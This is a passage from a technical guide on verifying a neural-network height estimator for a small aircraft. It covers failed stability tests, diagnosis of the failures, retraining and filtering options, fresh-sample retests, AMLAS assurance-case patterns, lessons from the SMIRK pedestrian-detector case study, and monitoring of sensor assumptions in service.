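| Worst-case search | Errors up to 0.825 m; violations at all 200 reference inputs; none undecided |
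| Verdict | Claim not supported; failures F1 to F3 open |
| Sign-off | Tester, independent reviewer and safety assessor, with names and dates |

The observed rate is less than half the limit of 0.001, but the claim still fails. If the true rate were exactly 0.001, a sample of this size would contain three or fewer violations about 11% of the time, which is too often for 95% confidence. The applicant also planned to make claims about all 36 cells at once, and at this sample size even one violation in a cell would then make the claim for that cell fail.

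The worst-case search is consistent with the earlier calculation for standing water, which showed that no accurate estimator using a single reading could keep every shift within 0.80 m. The applicant can therefore only limit how often larger shifts occur.

### Finding the cause of each failure

The tester first reruns the three inputs to confirm the violations, then examines nearby inputs. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance is safe at all but three tested values. They suggest gathering more data around those points to find exactly which conditions cause the problem. These samples help with diagnosis but must not count towards the violation rate, because the tester chose them for being close to known failures.

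| Failure | Height and pitch | Altimeter error | Shift | Gain | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.8 m, 7.4° | +0.83 m | +0.82 m | 0.99 | Large altimeter error |
| F2 | 3.6 m, 6.1° | −0.85 m | −0.84 m | 0.99 | Large altimeter error |
| F3 | 1.1 m, 9.6° | +0.52 m | +0.88 m | 1.7 | Excessive gain in the network |

Only F3 is attributable to the network. With this noise model, a perfect estimator with a gain of 0.99 would violate the tolerance in about 0.034% of samples, or 2.2 times in 6,576, so F1 and F2 are about what altimeter noise alone would cause.

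Sometimes a sample fails because the test itself is faulty, for example when a program adds the same noise twice. The tester should then keep the failure in the log, with proof of the fault, and check whether the same mistake affected samples that passed, because deleting only the failures would bias the result.

### Choosing a response

Retraining could correct F3 but not F1 or F2, and the applicant would then have to repeat the tests in all 36 cells.

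Filtering the altimeter readings would help with F1 and F2. Averaging four readings reduces independent noise from 0.20 to 0.10 m, and a perfect estimator would then almost never exceed the tolerance. But at ten readings per second, the average is 0.15 seconds old, so in a descent at 1 m/s it lags by 0.15 m, half of the 0.30 m accuracy budget. Ripples on the water might also cause similar errors in successive readings, which would make averaging less effective. The filter would not correct the network's excessive gain near F3.

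SMIRK shows that a filter can improve one result while worsening another. Its requirements allowed false detections, including badly placed boxes, in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m. In an independent test the rate was 0.21%. Adding a filter that rejects images unlike the training data reduced it to 0.015%, which met the requirement. But the filter also rejected real pedestrians, and the miss rate within 50 m rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the 7% limit.

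According to the counts in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them involved men. If men and women appeared equally often at that distance, the miss rate was about 8% for men and 0.8% for children. The paper calls children the most troublesome group and confirms that they meet the limits. Men would have failed the 7% limit if it had applied to each group separately, but it applied only to pedestrians overall.

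Narrowing the ODD by removing this cell would avoid retraining or adding a filter, but the aircraft could then not land on standing water with its nose more than 5° up. The network has no input for the surface, so the aircraft or its operator would need another way to recognise water. Agogino and colleagues warn that shortcomings in a model can force a change in the definition of the operating environment, which may affect the system's requirements, safety assessment and architecture. The applicant should therefore not treat removing a cell as only a change to the test plan.

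Revising the tolerance is legitimate only if the safety assessment supports it. A limit of 0.90 m would remove all three failures without making the landing gear any stronger. It may be reasonable, however, to treat upward and downward shifts differently, because an estimate that is too high keeps the motors running for longer, so the aircraft might touch down at 1 m/s under power instead of falling. If the assessment allowed a larger upward shift, only F2 would remain a violation. With one violation in 6,576 samples, the upper limit for claims about all 36 cells would be about 0.0013, so the claim would still fail.

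The best response in this example is probably to retrain the network and average the readings, if the aircraft can tolerate the extra delay from averaging. EASA also asks applicants to feed measured performance back into the safety assessment. Adding the stability results to that assessment would let the safety team check the effect of the delay.

### Why a retest needs fresh samples

If the developers added the three failing inputs to the training data and reran the same 6,576 samples, the network might pass them all because it had learned those inputs, even if its violation rate on other inputs had not changed. The retest therefore needs new reference inputs, new noise and a seed that the developers do not know in advance. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* likewise requires test data to be separate from the data used for learning.

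Using fresh samples for each test does not remove the effect of repeated attempts. If a developer retrains five times without improving the network, and every version has a violation rate of exactly 0.001, the chance that at least one version passes a test at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. The record should list every attempt, and an applicant who expects to need several should divide the permitted error among them beforehand.

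The applicant should also reconsider the size of the test. Without a filter, even a perfect estimator has only about an 11% chance of passing a test that allows no violations in 6,576 samples. A test that allows up to 29 violations in 50,000 samples is just as strict about violation rates of 0.001 or more, but a perfect estimator would pass it more than 99% of the time. At 10 microseconds per evaluation, the larger test takes about a second.

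### From the record to an assurance case

AMLAS divides building an assurance case into six stages, from scoping the argument to deploying the model, and provides an argument pattern for each. A pattern is a template that the applicant completes with the project's claims and evidence.

The pattern for verification starts with the claim that the network meets a particular safety requirement. The applicant supports this claim with test results, formal proofs or both, and shows that the verification was sufficiently independent of development. The applicant also has to explain why the test data are sufficient.

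| Element | Entry for the height estimator |
|---|---|
| Claim | In every ODD cell, altimeter error shifts the estimate by more than 0.80 m in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples |
| Context | The hazard, the aircraft's use of the estimate, and the versions of the model and ODD |
| Assumptions | The altimeter's errors match the calibration, and the aircraft stays within the ODD |
| Evidence | The results for all 36 cells, the failure log and the calibration report |
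| Doubts | Few calibration sessions over water, gusts, and differences between altimeters |

As long as one cell fails, the claim about every cell is false. The applicant could rewrite it as a claim about the average over all flights, which would probably be true, but readers would learn little from it about the risk of landing on water.

Differences between altimeters are a serious concern because the test drew a new bias for every sample and so measured only the fleet's average. An aircraft whose altimeter always reads 0.20 m too high would exceed the tolerance over water in about 0.12% of its readings, even with a perfect estimator and no filter, and would fail the requirement. A reviewer can find this problem only if the record explains how the tester drew the bias.

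Hawkins and colleagues include two further claims in the verification pattern but do not develop them. The first is that the test platform sufficiently represents the computer that will run the network, and the second is that the mathematical model used in a proof represents the real network. An applicant needs evidence for both, since converting a network can alter its output.

They also warn against results with no practical meaning. A proof that an image classifier tolerates a change of 0.06 in every pixel of one image is little evidence of how it performs in rain. The height estimator avoids this problem because its limits are in metres, but a camera-based estimator would need evidence that connects pixel changes to real noise or weather.

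### What SMIRK's safety case shows

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is useful because it publishes a complete example, including the software, the data and all 34 documents that AMLAS requires. The team describes the work as the first complete application of AMLAS by people who had not developed the method. Engineers from a company that did not help develop the network led its verification, using 208,884 images that the developers had never used.

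The case also records known weaknesses. The filter could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from other objects at very short range, so the team switched it off below 10 m. Pedestrians partly outside the image were harder to detect, and the network with the filter missed 22% of them. Other engineers can use this information to design safeguards, which they could not do with only an overall score.

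All the evidence comes from a simulator, and the team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The scenes varied in the objects the team placed in them and in the clouds, but in almost nothing else. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The team ran 38 driving scenarios and repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings, such as speeds and distances. These runs test sensitivity to the traffic situation, but not the network's response to noise from a real camera.

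The filter's uneven effect also shows a limit of argument patterns. SMIRK's argument has evidence for every branch, and the results meet the stated requirements, but those requirements allow a high miss rate for one group. A reviewer therefore has to examine the numbers as well as the argument's structure.

### Recent developments in safety arguments

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers trained by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. If the controller fails a requirement during verification, the team may have to return to an earlier stage, such as data management. Each row of the noise record would count complete runs, as in other closed-loop tests.

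*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) calculates confidence values for the safety argument of an object detector and links them to evidence about the model and its operation. This could help keep the argument up to date as conditions change. But a single value can hide a known failure, just as an average error can. If the height estimator passed in 35 of 36 cells but failed over water, a score of 97% would not show where it failed.

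*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) concerns driving systems that combine vision, language and action in one model. It finds that most earlier studies emphasise reusing argument structures to improve quality and save effort. Some researchers also use language models to write assurance cases or to find "defeaters", reasons an argument may fail. A language model might identify that altimeters differ in their bias, but only measurements can show by how much. Similarly, an argument structure that suited one aircraft provides no evidence about another aircraft's sensors.

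### Changes that void the record

A change to the system rarely invalidates the whole record, so the applicant can save work by identifying which results depend on the part that changed.

| Change | Results that no longer hold | Results that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| New altimeter model or antenna position | Noise figures and violation rates | Proofs, if all the new errors stay within the proved range |
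| Retraining | All stability results | ODD cells and sensor calibration |
| New conversion or target computer | Results for the inference model | Results for the trained model |
| New filter in front of the network | Results for the filter and network together | Calibration of the unfiltered altimeter |
| Larger ODD | The claim about every cell | Results for the original cells |
| New tolerance | Violation counts and verdicts | Individual shifts, if the tester stored them |
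| More time spent over water | Violation rates per flight hour | Results for each cell |

Hawkins and colleagues require repeating the deployment stage whenever an update changes the component in service. Before anyone reuses a trained network, EASA asks for an impact assessment that includes checking that the old and new ODDs are compatible. Bureau Veritas says a new operating environment or a significant loss of performance may also be a reason to reassess the risks, and expects the operator to specify how often to reassess them.

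Storing every output shift, instead of only the number of violations, lets the tester recount the violations without rerunning the network if the tolerance changes, for example from 0.80 to 0.70 m. The stored values should not be used to choose the new tolerance, because the applicant could then pick a limit that the network already meets.

### Checking the assumptions in service

Hawkins and colleagues require monitoring of the key assumptions about the system and its environment throughout its operation, with measures to reduce the risk if an assumption fails. For the height estimator, the most important assumptions concern the altimeter's errors and the surfaces below the aircraft.

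Bias is simple to check while the aircraft stands still on the ground, because its true height is known and can be subtracted from the average altimeter reading. If the noise is independent between readings and has a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.01 m. This check would miss a scale error, which grows with height.

Software can estimate the noise in flight from the difference between successive readings, after subtracting the height change that the vertical speed predicts. A constant bias cancels out. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 m produces differences with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.20 = 0.28 m. A ten-minute flight that spends 3% of its time over water gives about 180 readings there, which is usually enough to distinguish noise of 0.20 m from noise of 0.25 m.

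Slow errors are hard to detect from successive differences. An error with a correlation time of 10 seconds looks ten times smaller in this check than independent noise of the same size, although it could be more dangerous during a landing. To detect it, the operator has to compare the altimeter with another instrument, such as an accurate satellite receiver on a sample of flights.

Checking the ODD is easy for height and pitch, which the aircraft measures, but harder for the surface. The operator could identify water with a camera or from the strength of the radar echo, and would have to test that method too. If the logs showed that aircraft spent 10% of their time over water instead of 3%, the results for each cell would still hold, but the expected number of violations per flight hour would rise.

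The operator should log every flight or a random sample of flights. Data only from flights with an alarm would exaggerate the noise, while data only from successful landings would understate it. Agogino and colleagues suggest using data gathered in service to confirm a network's performance. These data could also replace the uncertain noise figures for rare cells.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends further research on real-time monitoring. Monitoring cannot replace tests before approval, because it may detect a problem only after the aircraft has encountered it. The record should therefore state in advance what happens when a check fails. For example, if the altimeter noise over water exceeded 0.20 m, the operator could suspend landings on water until the tester had rerun the affected rows of tests with the new noise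 figures.
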